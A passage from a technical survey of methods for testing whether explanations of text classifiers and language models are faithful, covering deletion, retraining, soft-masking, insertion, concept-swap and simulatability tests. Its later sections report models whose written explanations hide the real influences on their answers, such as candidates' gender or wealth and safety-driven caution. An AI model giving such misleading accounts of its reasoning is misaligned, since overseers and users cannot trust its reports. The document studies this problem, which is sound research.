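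Madsen, Reddy and Chandar found direct evidence of this when they gave completely masked texts to RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, after ordinary training on a task. A sensible classifier given only the length of a text would predict the most common class. RoBERTa did worse than that, so its predictions on heavily masked text were partly an artefact of the masking.

Deletion can also make a correct explanation fail the test. *Counterfactual Evaluation for Explainable AI* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two reviews that are identical except that one ends in "good" and the other in "bad". The classifier calls the first positive and the second negative. Suppose the explanation for each one correctly picks out the last word. Deleting that word leaves the same text in both cases, so the classifier must give both the same class. One of the two predictions therefore doesn't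 change, and the test counts its explanation as a failure.

This problem is less serious when the test measures the drop in probability instead of a change of class, and it can be useful that every version of the comment leaves the same remainder. The invented classifier gave the comment 0.58 with "Christian" and 0.62 with "Jewish". Deleting the religion always leaves "My neighbour is annoying", which scores 0.50, so comprehensiveness is 0.30 for "Muslim", 0.08 for "Christian" and 0.12 for "Jewish". Comprehensiveness for "Muslim" exceeds the average of the other two by 0.20, which equals the comment's individual unfairness. Because the remainder's score is subtracted from all three probabilities, it cancels out of this comparison, along with any distortion in it.

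Ge and colleagues propose changing the highlighted words instead of deleting them. Their method searches for other values of those words that change the predicted class, then divides the share of texts where it succeeds by the average size of the edit. An explanation scores well if small edits to its words change many predictions. They checked the test on logistic regression, a simple model whose weights give the true importance of each word, and report that it was among the tests that agreed best with that true importance. But logistic regression is an easy case because it adds up the contributions of separate words. For text, the search can also adjust the numbers that represent a word until they no longer correspond to any real word, which brings back the problem of unnatural input.

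### Retraining on masked text

One remedy is to train a classifier on masked text, so that masked inputs resemble its training data. Computer vision researchers developed a test that does this, called ROAR ("remove and retrain"), and Madsen and colleagues adapted it to text in 2021. An evaluator masks the 10% of tokens with the highest attribution scores in every text in the dataset, trains a new classifier on the masked texts, and measures its performance. The evaluator repeats this at 20%, 30% and so on, then repeats the process with random tokens masked. If the attribution is faithful, masking its top tokens should hurt performance more than masking random ones.

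Redundant words also cause trouble here. The study gives the example of a review that reads "The movie is great. I really liked it." If the classifier used only "great", a faithful attribution might highlight that word alone. Once "great" is deleted, the new classifier can learn to use "liked" instead, and its performance hardly drops. The small drop could then mean either that the attribution is unfaithful or that the dataset contains redundant clues.

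The researchers' solution, Recursive ROAR, computes a new attribution after each round of masking. When "great" is masked and the retrained classifier relies on "liked", a faithful attribution will highlight "liked", and the next round will mask it. They tested this on artificial data with 16 features, four of which carried the same information while the rest carried none. Recursive ROAR produced the same curve as removing the features in the correct order, but the original ROAR did not.

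They then tested four attribution methods on eight datasets, using RoBERTa and an LSTM, an older type of network. They scored each method by the area between its performance curve and the random one, as a percentage of the largest area they considered possible. No method was best throughout. Integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a blank input to the real text, scored 57% for RoBERTa on a dataset of sentence pairs but −14% for the LSTM on the same dataset, which is worse than random. It also took about 50 times as much computation as a plain gradient, and its results rarely justified this. The largest drops in performance usually came from the first 10% or 20% of tokens, which suggests that the methods rank the most important words fairly well and the others poorly.

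For a bias audit, the biggest drawback of Recursive ROAR is that it tests a series of newly trained classifiers instead of the one people are using. Its result therefore describes how well an attribution method works for a type of model on a dataset. Recursive ROAR also takes a lot of computation. With ten levels of masking and five repetitions, as in the study, evaluating one attribution method on one dataset requires about 50 rounds of training.

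Masking can also reveal a review's correct class. The study computed attributions for the correct class, so "bad" would tend to disappear from negative reviews and remain in positive ones. A new classifier could then learn that "bad" signals a positive review. According to the researchers, this can make an attribution look less faithful than it is, but never more.

### Training the classifier to accept masks

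Madsen, Reddy and Chandar avoid the repeated retraining by including masked texts when they first train the classifier on its task. They leave half of the texts in each batch intact and mask a random share of the tokens, from none to all, in each of the others. The classifier learns to classify texts with any combination of words missing, so the evaluator can run the deletion test on that same classifier.

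On 16 datasets, this training did not reduce the classifier's performance on ordinary text, although it took roughly twice as long and was sometimes unstable on artificial reasoning tasks. On completely masked text, the classifier now did as well as guessing the most common class. The researchers also ran a check that most other remedies lack, comparing the classifier's internal activity on texts masked by each attribution method with its activity on randomly masked texts. In a statistical test, the two were consistently compatible only when the classifier was trained on masked texts.

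Madsen and colleagues could then compare attribution methods more reliably. On sentences from film reviews, they again measured the area between the performance curves for random masking and for each method. Leave-one-out scored 51.6 percentage points, a plain gradient 12.2, and one version of input × gradient −3.7. A search for the masking order that reduced the classifier's performance most scored 56.4.

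Some of this advantage is built in, because leave-one-out finds important words by masking them and the test checks them the same way. The search goes further and optimises the test score directly. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) mentions a similar general criticism, that deletion tests are themselves a kind of attribution method and may simply give higher scores to the methods most like them. Leave-one-out also benefits more legitimately from the new training, since its masked texts now resemble the classifier's training data.

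The method requires control over training and a model with a mask token, so it can't be used by an outside auditor or on a classifier already in service. Many large language models have no mask token. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar suggest that a prompt could state that parts of the text are redacted, but they leave masking support for these models to future work.

### Masking part of each word

Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, partly erase every token instead of removing some tokens completely. A model represents each token as a long list of numbers. For a token with attribution score $a$ between 0 and 1, their version of sufficiency keeps each number with probability $a$ and sets the others to zero, while their version of comprehensiveness keeps each number with probability $1-a$. A token with a score of 0.9 therefore loses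 about 90% of its numbers in the comprehensiveness test, and a token with a score of 0.1 loses about 10%.

If $x'$ is the partly masked text and $x_0$ is an input of all zeros, soft comprehensiveness is

$$\text{Soft-NC} = \frac{\max\big(0,\; f_{\hat{y}}(x) - f_{\hat{y}}(x')\big)}{\max\big(0,\; f_{\hat{y}}(x) - f_{\hat{y}}(x_0)\big)}$$

The denominator is the drop that a blank input causes, so a score of 1 means that partial masking caused as large a drop as erasing everything. Soft sufficiency is one minus the same kind of fraction, calculated on a separate partly masked text. Higher scores are therefore better, unlike with the sufficiency score in *ERASER*.

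Zhao and Aletras evaluated the new measures by their diagnosticity, which is how often a measure scores a real attribution above a random one. Across four datasets and five attribution methods, diagnosticity rose from 0.394 with the older version of comprehensiveness to 0.529 with the soft version, and from 0.349 to 0.462 for sufficiency. Both are clear improvements, but a coin flip would score 0.5, and even soft comprehensiveness, the better of the two new measures, fell below that on two of the four datasets. The older measures may score so low partly because the formulas set negative drops to zero, which can produce ties that count as failures.

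The formulas can also give an uninformative attribution a perfect score on both tests. If every token gets a score of 1, the sufficiency test keeps the whole text and the comprehensiveness test erases it. An evaluator can prevent this by rescaling the attribution scores so that they can't all be high, but the choice of scale then affects the results. *Noiser* (2025), which applies the soft measures to large language models, adds the sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores to get one faithfulness score. Adding them would not fix the problem, because the uninformative attribution would get the maximum total.

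### Comparing scores between classifiers

A different fault appears when someone compares AOPC scores from two classifiers. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues demonstrate it with two tiny models that add up four features, each equal to 1:

$$f_1 = 0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4 \qquad f_2 = 0.0x_1 + 0.1x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.2x_4$$

The weights are the true explanation, so an attribution equal to them is perfectly faithful. Removing the features of $f_1$ one at a time, from most to least important, lowers its output by a cumulative 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, an average of 0.75. For $f_2$ the drops are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, an average of 0.90. The second model gets a better score only because it relies mainly on one feature.

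The highest achievable score also depends on how the model combines features. If either of two words is enough for a prediction, removing the first one has no effect, so even the best possible explanation scores lower. In two more of their examples, the highest achievable comprehensiveness was 0.60 when either feature of a pair was enough and 0.925 when the model needed both.

Edin and colleagues found similar differences between real classifiers. On short Yelp reviews, the highest achievable AOPC averaged around 0.3 for one classifier and 0.8 for another. A score of 0.25 would be close to perfect for the first and poor for the second. They list eleven published studies that had compared such scores across models. To make the scores comparable, they rescale each one between the lowest and highest values that any ordering of the tokens could achieve:

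$$\mathrm{NAOPC} = \frac{\mathrm{AOPC} - \mathrm{AOPC}_{\min}}{\mathrm{AOPC}_{\max} - \mathrm{AOPC}_{\min}}$$

Both perfect explanations in the example then score 1.

They tested the rescaling on twelve language models and eight attribution methods. It often changed which models appeared to have the most faithful explanations. On news articles, the correlation between the rankings of models by comprehensiveness before and after rescaling was only 0.25. Rescaling mattered much less for comparing attribution methods on the same model, where the correlations ranged from 0.81 to 0.99. A team that only wants to choose a method for one classifier can probably skip it.

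A team that wants to know whether explanations became more faithful after it reduced a classifier's bias has to rescale the AOPC scores before comparing them. If the new classifier relies on more words, its raw AOPC could fall even though the explanations are just as faithful. Edin and colleagues say that rescaling is needed even to compare two training runs of the same model with different random seeds.

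Finding the exact limits means trying every order of the tokens, which is feasible only for very short texts. On a high-end graphics chip, an approximate search took about a minute for a text of 100 tokens and about ten minutes for one of 512. At that speed, 1,000 long texts would take almost a week, although the same limits then work for every attribution method. The news articles required a search 200 times as wide. Rescaling also doesn't make the texts any more natural, since the search masks tokens in the same way.

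### What goes in the gap

An evaluator who removes a word must either replace it with something or give the classifier a shorter text. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) investigated how much this choice matters for image classifiers. They scored more than 15 attribution methods with a deletion test on over 2,000 photographs, replacing the most important pixels with noise, a single colour or a local average, among other things. The ranking of the methods changed substantially depending on the replacement. They warn that someone could pick a replacement to make a favoured method look good.

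They also proved that this happens in a simple linear model, where each feature contributes its value times its weight. Suppose one feature has a weight of 3 and a value of 1, and another has a weight of 1 and a value of 5. Setting a feature to zero changes the output by 3 for the first and 5 for the second, so the second looks more important. Adding the same small amount of noise to each changes the output three times as much for the first, so the first looks more important. Methods that multiply the gradient by the input are optimal when features are set to zero, and methods that use the gradient alone are optimal when noise is added. Both rankings are valid because the two replacements define "important" differently.

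The researchers wanted a replacement that removes information without making the image strange, and none of the common ones did both. Replacements that removed more information also made the images less like those the classifier was trained on. The reverse test, which starts from a blank image and adds the most important pixels first, gave a more stable ranking. But about 80% of the score came from images that were very unlike normal photographs, so the stability does little to show that the test is reliable. Sufficiency has a similar weakness, because it also keeps a small part of the input and discards the rest.

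Picard and colleagues did not test text, so their results don't show how much the rankings of text methods would change. But the linear example doesn't depend on pixels, and people evaluating text explanations face a similar choice. When they remove a word, they can close the gap, insert a mask token or set the numbers representing the word to zero. Edin and colleagues used mask tokens for their other models but had to use an end-of-text marker for GPT-2, which has no mask token.

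### Tests that keep the text natural

Zaman and Belinkov avoid damaged texts by using translations. They give a multilingual model a sentence in English and its translation into, say, German, compute an attribution for each, and match up the corresponding words. A faithful method should give matching words similar scores, because the model presumably does the same thing in both languages.

They tried this with models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. The best method, a version of input × gradient, had an average correlation of 0.72 between languages, compared with 0.15 for occlusion and 0.04 for LIME. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar found nearly the reverse with masks, where occlusion did very well, although the models and tasks were different. Madsen and colleagues object that a model may rely on different clues in different languages, in which case a faithful attribution should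 differ too. A method that always highlights the same kind of word, such as nouns, could also score well on this test, whatever the model does.

Manna and Sett (2024), in *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations*, look for small changes that make the classifier change its answer. They argue that if two nearly identical texts get different answers, the model must have reasoned differently about them, and a faithful attribution should show it. They call the size of the difference adversarial sensitivity:

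$$d = 1 - \frac{\tau + 1}{2}$$

Here $\tau$ is the correlation between the two rankings of the words. Identical rankings give a $d$ of 0, unrelated rankings 0.5 and opposite rankings 1.

In the running example, at a threshold of 0.7, changing "Muslim" to "Christian" changes the comment's label from toxic to non-toxic. If the attribution still ranked "annoying" first and the religion last, it would not show why the label changed.

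To find such pairs, Manna and Sett replaced words with near-synonyms, made small spelling changes, or altered details such as names, places and numbers. They kept a pair only if the classifier was at least 70% confident in its new answer. The table gives their results for BERT on film review sentences, next to those from the three older tests.

| Attribution method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Leave-one-out agreement | Sensitivity: synonyms | Sensitivity: spelling | Sensitivity: names and numbers |
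|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.68 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| SHAP | 0.61 | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Gradient | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Input × gradient | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Integrated gradients × input | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.85 |

LIME and SHAP did well on every test, but the rankings of the other methods depended on the test. A plain gradient was middling on the deletion tests and by far the worst on the new test, adversarial sensitivity. Input × gradient was poor on the deletion tests but among the best on adversarial sensitivity.

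Manna and Sett describe their test as necessary but not sufficient, meaning that a faithful method should pass it but passing doesn't prove that a method is faithful. The test has problems even as a necessary one. A method that ranked words at random each time would score about 0.5, far above the plain gradient and close to integrated gradients. Scores above 0.5 mean that the ranking partly reversed, and for some methods this may happen almost automatically. When the predicted class flips, a word that counted in favour of the prediction now counts against it, so any method that shows the direction of each word's effect will tend to reverse its ranking. A method that shows only the strength of each effect can't do this, however faithful it is.

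The test also assumes that a faithful method will give different explanations for adversarial inputs. Zhao and Aletras cite other researchers who warn that this assumption is risky. A classifier might weigh almost every word the same way in both texts, and a small change in one text could still tip the decision.

The experiments provide little evidence about hate speech. Manna and Sett included a dataset of hateful and harmless tweets, but their two classifiers were right only 52% and 54% of the time, barely better than guessing between two classes. Changing names, places and numbers is the attack most like swapping social groups, but it succeeded less often than the others, so its scores are based on fewer examples.

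### What to report with a score

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of attribution methods, concludes that every method makes assumptions and that researchers should state them along with the results. The same applies to the tests. A comprehensiveness score of 0.30 is hard to interpret unless the evaluator also reports four choices.

The report should say how the evaluator handled deleted words, for example by closing the gaps or inserting mask tokens. This choice can determine which explanation method scores best, so it's worth running the test with at least two options and checking whether the ranking holds.

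Evaluators use the same metric names for averages over different deletion sizes. In *ERASER*, DeYoung and colleagues averaged over five sizes from 1% to 50%, while Edin and colleagues removed tokens one at a time until none were left. Percentages also work badly for short texts. In a five-word comment, one word is 20%, so the three smallest sizes in *ERASER* amount to less than a word each. Zhao and Aletras found that scores rose as they lengthened the rationale, but that on two datasets of short texts the measures eventually got worse at distinguishing real attributions from random ones. A long random rationale is likely to include some important words by chance.

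The evaluator should say whether the test used the deployed classifier, a retrained copy or a version that had learned to accept masks. They should also report the classifier's accuracy, as the tweet experiment shows. If the report compares different classifiers, it should give rescaled scores.

Comprehensiveness scores should be compared with those of a random ranking. If deleting "annoying" gives a comprehensiveness of 0.20 but deleting a random word gives 0.18 on average, the attribution is barely better than chance. *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) divides each score by the random one, so anything above 1 is better than chance. This ratio is easy to read, but it becomes unstable when the random score is close to zero. On one of the datasets in *ERASER*, random rankings had a comprehensiveness of 0.000, and dividing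 by that would make even a useless attribution look impressive. Reporting both scores separately avoids the problem.

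## Testing explanations that a model writes in words

Deletion tests work only when an explanation points to particular words. A language model prompted to classify "My Muslim neighbour is annoying" might answer "toxic" and explain that the comment shows contempt for someone who lives nearby. An evaluator can guess that "someone who lives nearby" means "neighbour", but the explanation doesn't identify any tokens to delete. *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) gives this as the reason that the older tests can't be applied directly to written explanations. Such explanations often contain words that are not in the input, and they can appeal to background knowledge that deleting words would not remove.

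Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that prompted language models cause further problems for deletion tests. The same prompt can produce different answers on different runs, so a new answer may have nothing to do with the deleted word. Removing something as small as a comma can also change the answer. And a model may keep its answer after every relevant word is deleted, because it relies on what it learned in training. Herrewijnen and colleagues treat this last problem as a weakness of the tests, but they accept that it can also be a sign of an unfaithful explanation.

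### Reasons written before and after the answer

*The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) calls faithfulness in the usual sense "explanatory faithfulness" and distinguishes it from causal faithfulness. Causal faithfulness also requires the model's answer to depend on the text of the explanation, so only reasoning that comes before the answer can be causally faithful.

An evaluator can test causal faithfulness by altering the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes. A model can pass this test even if its reasoning leaves out a bias. For example, it might answer "toxic" because it reasoned that the comment insults a neighbour. But the word "Muslim" might have made it read the comment as an insult, and the reasoning wouldn't mention religion. An auditor therefore needs to test explanatory faithfulness whether the reasons come before or after the answer.

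### Inserting a word

Atanasova and colleagues approach the problem from the opposite direction to a deletion test. They insert a word into the text and run the model again. If the answer changes, the new word made a difference, so the new explanation ought to mention it. For an original text $x$, a text $x'$ with the words $W$ inserted, and the explanation $e(x')$ that comes with the new answer, the explanation counts as unfaithful if

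$$\hat{y}(x') \neq \hat{y}(x) \quad \text{and} \quad W \cap e(x') = \varnothing$$

In one example, a model is given a text saying that a man in a black suit is playing an instrument, and has to judge the statement "A tall person in a suit." It answers that the statement may or may not be true, because not all men are tall. When the statement becomes "A tall person in a blue suit", the model correctly answers that it contradicts the text, but it explains that "a man is not a tall person" and never mentions the colour.

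The invented classifier would fail in the same way. It gives "My neighbour is annoying" a 0.50 probability of being toxic, and inserting "Muslim" raises this to 0.80. At a threshold of 0.7, the insertion changes the decision from non-toxic to toxic, so an explanation that mentions only an insult to a neighbour is unfaithful.

The researchers tested versions of T5, a small language model, trained on human examples to write explanations. A second copy of T5 proposed up to four insertions at each of four places in a text, and the researchers also tried inserting random adjectives and adverbs. They used three datasets. The model judges whether one sentence follows from another in e-SNLI, answers multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge in CoS-E, and picks which of two sentences violates common sense in ComVE. For each dataset, the table shows the set-up with the most failures.

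| Dataset | Texts where an insertion changed the answer | Share of those where the explanation left it out | Failures as a share of all texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 67% | 55% | 37% |
| CoS-E | 67% | 88% | 59% |
| ComVE | 62% | 84% | 52% |

Atanasova and colleagues stress that the last column doesn't measure how often the models' ordinary explanations are unfaithful. The evaluator searches for an insertion that makes the explanation fail, so a longer search can find more failures. The test also covers only explanations that follow a changed answer. An insertion might change the answer indirectly, by shifting the model's attention to other words. The researchers expect this to be rare and think the explanation should mention the insertion even then.

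Matching words literally can also cause false alarms, because an explanation might paraphrase the inserted word. A manual check of 800 texts found no paraphrases, but the model tested was T5, a small model trained on short explanations. A current chatbot that wrote "his faith" instead of "Muslim" would wrongly fail the test unless the evaluator accepted paraphrases.

Atanasova and colleagues also devised a counterpart to sufficiency for written explanations, in which they build a new input from the explanation and check whether the model gives the same answer. They could do this for every ComVE text by replacing the sensible sentence of the pair with the explanation, and between 23% and 40% of the explanations failed the test. On e-SNLI they could build inputs only for the 39% to 45% of texts whose explanations followed a fixed pattern, such as one thing being the same as another. They found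 no way to build inputs for CoS-E. An explanation of a toxicity decision would probably be just as hard to turn back into a comment.

*Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) still uses the insertion test, applying it to explanations that a model has revised. A GPT model writes 20 different insertions for each text.

### Measuring how far the prediction moves

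Siegel and colleagues found two faults in the insertion test. A model can get a perfect score by copying out the whole input as its explanation, because the copy always contains the inserted word. The test also measures only whether the answer changes, not the size of the effect, so it counts an insertion that moves a probability from 49% to 51% but not one that moves it from 1% to 49%.

Their correlational version asks whether explanations mention influential words more often than unimportant ones. It measures the influence of an insertion by the total variation distance between the model's probabilities before and after it:

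$$\mathrm{TVD}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{y} \left| P(y) - Q(y) \right|$$

With two classes, this is simply the change in the probability of either class. The evaluator then correlates these shifts with whether each explanation mentions the inserted word (1 for yes, 0 for no). Suppose the evaluator makes four insertions into "My neighbour is annoying":

| Inserted word | Probability of toxic | Shift from 0.50 | Mentioned in the explanation |
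|---|---|---|---|
| horrible | 0.90 | 0.40 | Yes |
| Muslim | 0.80 | 0.30 | No |
| elderly | 0.55 | 0.05 | No |
| new | 0.50 | 0.00 | No |

The average shift is 0.1875 and the average mention is 0.25. Writing $I_i$ for the shifts and $m_i$ for the mentions, the correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (I_i - \bar{I})(m_i - \bar{m})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (I_i - \bar{I})^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i (m_i - \bar{m})^2}} = \frac{0.2125}{\sqrt{0.1119}\,\sqrt{0.75}} \approx 0.73$$

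The correlation would be 0.97 if the explanations had also mentioned "Muslim", and −0.47 if they had mentioned only "elderly". Copying the input into the explanation no longer helps, because every inserted word is then mentioned, and a correlation can't be computed when mentions don't vary.

These explanations got a seemingly good correlation of 0.73, even though the one influential word they left out was the religion. The score gives no extra weight to that kind of omission. The published versions of the test insert ordinary adjectives and adverbs, so a word like "Muslim" would rarely be tested. An auditor could instead insert only words that name social groups, and report the results for those words separately.

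Siegel and colleagues tested three sizes of Llama 2, an open language model from Meta, on e-SNLI, ComVE and ECQA. ECQA is a newer set of everyday questions with longer explanations, and the results of the two tests differed most on it. When the largest model answered first and explained afterwards, its ECQA explanations left out a decisive word only 24% of the time, the best of the three datasets. But their correlation was only 0.083, the worst of the three and well below the 0.411 on e-SNLI, because the explanations repeated large parts of the question whether or not those parts mattered.

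*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, extended the work to 75 models and found a weakness in the correlation. Most random insertions barely affect a model. On ComVE, only 1.4% of insertions changed the answer of Qwen 2.5 72B, one of the largest models in the study. When influential words are this rare, the correlation heavily penalises explanations that mention unimportant words, so models score better when they write less.

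The effect is easiest to see in a simplified score that records only whether the answer changed. Let $p$ be the share of insertions that change the answer, $T$ the share of those that the explanations mention, $F$ the share of the other insertions that they mention, and $m = pT + (1-p)F$ the share mentioned overall. The correlation is then

$$\phi = (T - F)\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m(1-m)}}$$

Suppose a verbose model's explanations mention 80% of the insertions that change its answer and 40% of those that don't, while a terse model's mention 30% and 5%. The verbose model scores higher (0.41 against 0.33) if half of all insertions change the answer, but the terse model scores higher (0.11 against 0.08) if only 1% do, even though each model's mention rates are the same in both cases.

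The researchers therefore proposed a score that doesn't depend on $p$. They ask a model for explanations of several lengths, plot $T$ against $F$ for each length, and calculate the area under the curve. An area of 0.5 means mentions don't predict influence at all, and 1 means they predict it perfectly. If each model gave explanations of only one length, the talkative model would score 0.70 and the terse one about 0.63. This score and the simplified correlation also work with commercial models whose probabilities aren't available.

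On every measure, models that were better at the tasks also gave more faithful explanations, and larger models usually beat smaller ones of the same family. But large models still gave some clearly unfaithful explanations. In one text, an older man is sweeping the ground while someone else enters a building. Qwen 2.5 72B assigned a 99.8% probability that this neither proved nor ruled out that the man was outdoors. When "the building" was changed to "the greyish building", it assigned a 94% probability that he was outdoors. Its explanation was that he was sweeping the ground, which was also true in the original text.

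The researchers warn that their results could make models look more faithful than they are. On common-sense questions, an accurate model usually has no conflict between giving its real reason and giving one that people will like. If models tend to conceal only reasons people would disapprove of, such as someone's religion, these tests would overestimate the models' faithfulness in the cases that matter most.

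### Changing ideas instead of words

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) designed a test that can show which kinds of reasons a model leaves out of its explanations. They asked GPT-3.5 to choose between two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. Across 100 runs, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped only the genders, it chose the older candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. The explanations often cited age and skills, but none cited gender.

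The method makes this comparison for every idea, or concept, in a question:

1. A second language model lists the concepts in the text, such as the candidates' ages, and sorts them into broad categories.
2. It rewrites the text once for each change, replacing or removing one concept and keeping everything else.
3. The model under test answers the original and each rewritten version many times and explains its answers.
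4. The second model reads the explanations and records which concepts they present as influential.

The causal effect of a concept $C$ is the average difference between the model's answers to the rewritten texts and its answers to the original:

$$\mathrm{CE}(x, C) = \frac{1}{|\mathbb{C}'|}\sum_{c' \in \mathbb{C}'} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(Y \mid x_{c \to c'}) \,\|\, P(Y \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\mathbb{C}'$ is the set of alternative values of the concept, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. For the nurses, changing the split from 26–74 to 70–30 gives an effect of 0.7 ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.3 ln(0.30/0.74) ≈ 0.42. The explanation-implied effect is the share of explanations that present the concept as influential. For gender, it was zero. The faithfulness score for a question is the correlation between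 the two effects across all its concepts.

Both quantities are noisy, because each comes from a limited number of answers and a question may have only three or four concepts. Matton and colleagues therefore use a Bayesian hierarchical model to estimate the effects for all questions together. They assume that concepts in the same category, such as identity, have effects of similar size throughout a dataset, although the direction can vary. A second such model estimates the faithfulness scores and pulls a question's extreme score towards the dataset average.

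They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 30 questions adapted from BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, and collected 50 responses to each version of each question. Every question is about two people and doesn't give enough information to choose fairly between them. In one, a rich man and a low-income man are helping at a library bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with measurements while the rich man checks the oven, and the question is which of them is generally incompetent.

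| Concept | GPT-3.5: effect | GPT-3.5: mentioned | GPT-4o: effect | GPT-4o: mentioned | Claude: effect | Claude: mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the men were doing | 0.37 | 100% | 0.03 | 100% | 0.03 | 55% |
| What they had signed up for | 0.04 | 2% | 0.03 | 0% | 0.03 | 0% |
| Their wealth | 0.28 | 2% | 0.64 | 0% | 0.03 | 10% |
| Faithfulness score | 0.72 | | −0.34 | | 0.45 | |

GPT-4o always cited what the men were doing, which hardly affected its answers, and never cited their wealth, which affected its answers a lot. The correlation between its three pairs of numbers is about −0.50, which the hierarchical model shrinks to −0.34. GPT-3.5 scored much better, at 0.72, because the concept it mentioned most had the largest effect. But its explanations almost never mentioned wealth, which also influenced its answers, and an auditor who looked only at the score would miss this.

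Explanations can also omit influences other than prejudice. All three models nearly always declined to choose between the men, and the two GPT models gave the question's ambiguity as the reason. When the researchers removed the information about wealth, the question was still ambiguous, but both GPT models often picked the man asking for help. The mention of a social group had apparently made them more cautious, probably because of safety training, and their explanations didn't mention this. GPT-3.5 also showed real bias. When the researchers swapped the men's wealth, making the man asking for help the rich one, it became more than twice as likely to call him incompetent.

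Across the 30 questions, the faithfulness scores were 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. The 90% intervals overlap heavily (0.42 to 1.00 for GPT-3.5 and 0.24 to 0.86 for GPT-4o), so the order could easily be different on other questions. Matton and colleagues consider what the explanations hid more informative than the order. GPT-3.5's explanations more often hid social bias and GPT-4o's more often hid the model's caution, so GPT-3.5 may have had the more harmful fault despite its higher score. Telling the models to avoid stereotypes did not make their explanations more faithful, and sometimes made them less so.

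The scores were lower on 30 medical exam questions, at 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude. One patient's mental state on arrival influenced Claude's answers more than any other concept, but its explanations never mentioned it. All the explanations cited her vital signs, which had about a fifth of the effect.

The method relies on the second language model, which was GPT-4o in these experiments. Matton and colleagues found that its edits and judgements were good overall but contained some errors. The method also works less well when concepts are linked, since a model that can infer a person's group from a name may not change its answer when only the explicit mention is removed. It also needs many responses: 350 for a question with three concepts, each removed once and swapped once.

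### Predicting the model's next answer

Another approach tests whether an explanation helps someone predict how the model will answer in similar cases. If a model rejected a loan because of the applicant's debts, as it says, a reader of that explanation should be able to predict its answer for a similar applicant with fewer debts. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) use this test in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* to make the most favourable case so far for models' explanations of their own decisions.

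They argue that older tests are becoming less useful. One common method puts a misleading hint in the prompt and checks whether the model's explanation mentions using it, but these hints seldom mislead newer models. They quote a 2025 report in which Anthropic said it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness" for its model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

In their test, a predictor model sees a question, the answer from the model under test, and a second question that is slightly different. It predicts the answer to the second question, once without the explanation of the first answer and once with it. If $A_0$ is the predictor's accuracy without explanations and $A_1$ its accuracy with them, the normalized simulatability gain is

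$$\mathrm{NSG} = \frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}$$

The gain is the share of the predictor's errors that the explanations remove, after subtracting any new errors they cause. For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.05%, an increase of 9.55 percentage points out of a possible 27.5, so the gain was about 35%.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions. Most of the questions asked for a prediction about a person from a short profile, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee would soon resign. The second question in each of these pairs came from another real record that differed in at most two features. This design avoids the odd sentences that random insertions produce, and it also tests combinations of changes, whereas Matton and colleagues change one concept at a time.

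Explanations helped for every model, with average gains between 11% and 37% across five predictors. The researchers then replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer, and the gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues take this consistent difference as evidence that models have some knowledge of their own decisions that an outsider lacks. But around nine-tenths of the gain didn't require that knowledge, since a sensible account of why someone might give the same answer was nearly as useful. For GPT-5 models, explanations from other models achieved a gain of 31.7%, compared with 35.9% for their own, and the gap was even smaller in the other families.

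Some of the gain also came from correcting a common error among the predictors. Without explanations, they too often predicted that a small change to the question would change the answer. One predictor made this error in 35% of the cases where the answer stayed the same, and in 18% when it had the explanation. The two strongest predictors made the error less often without explanations, and explanations raised their accuracy by about 5 points, compared with 11 or 12 for the others.

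In the same study, between 6% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the next answer wrong after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing "the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve, so the men died in both versions. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same. Moral dilemmas like this one had the lowest average gain of the seven datasets, at 6%. For some models the explanations made predictions worse, with a gain of −30% for Gemma 3 12B.

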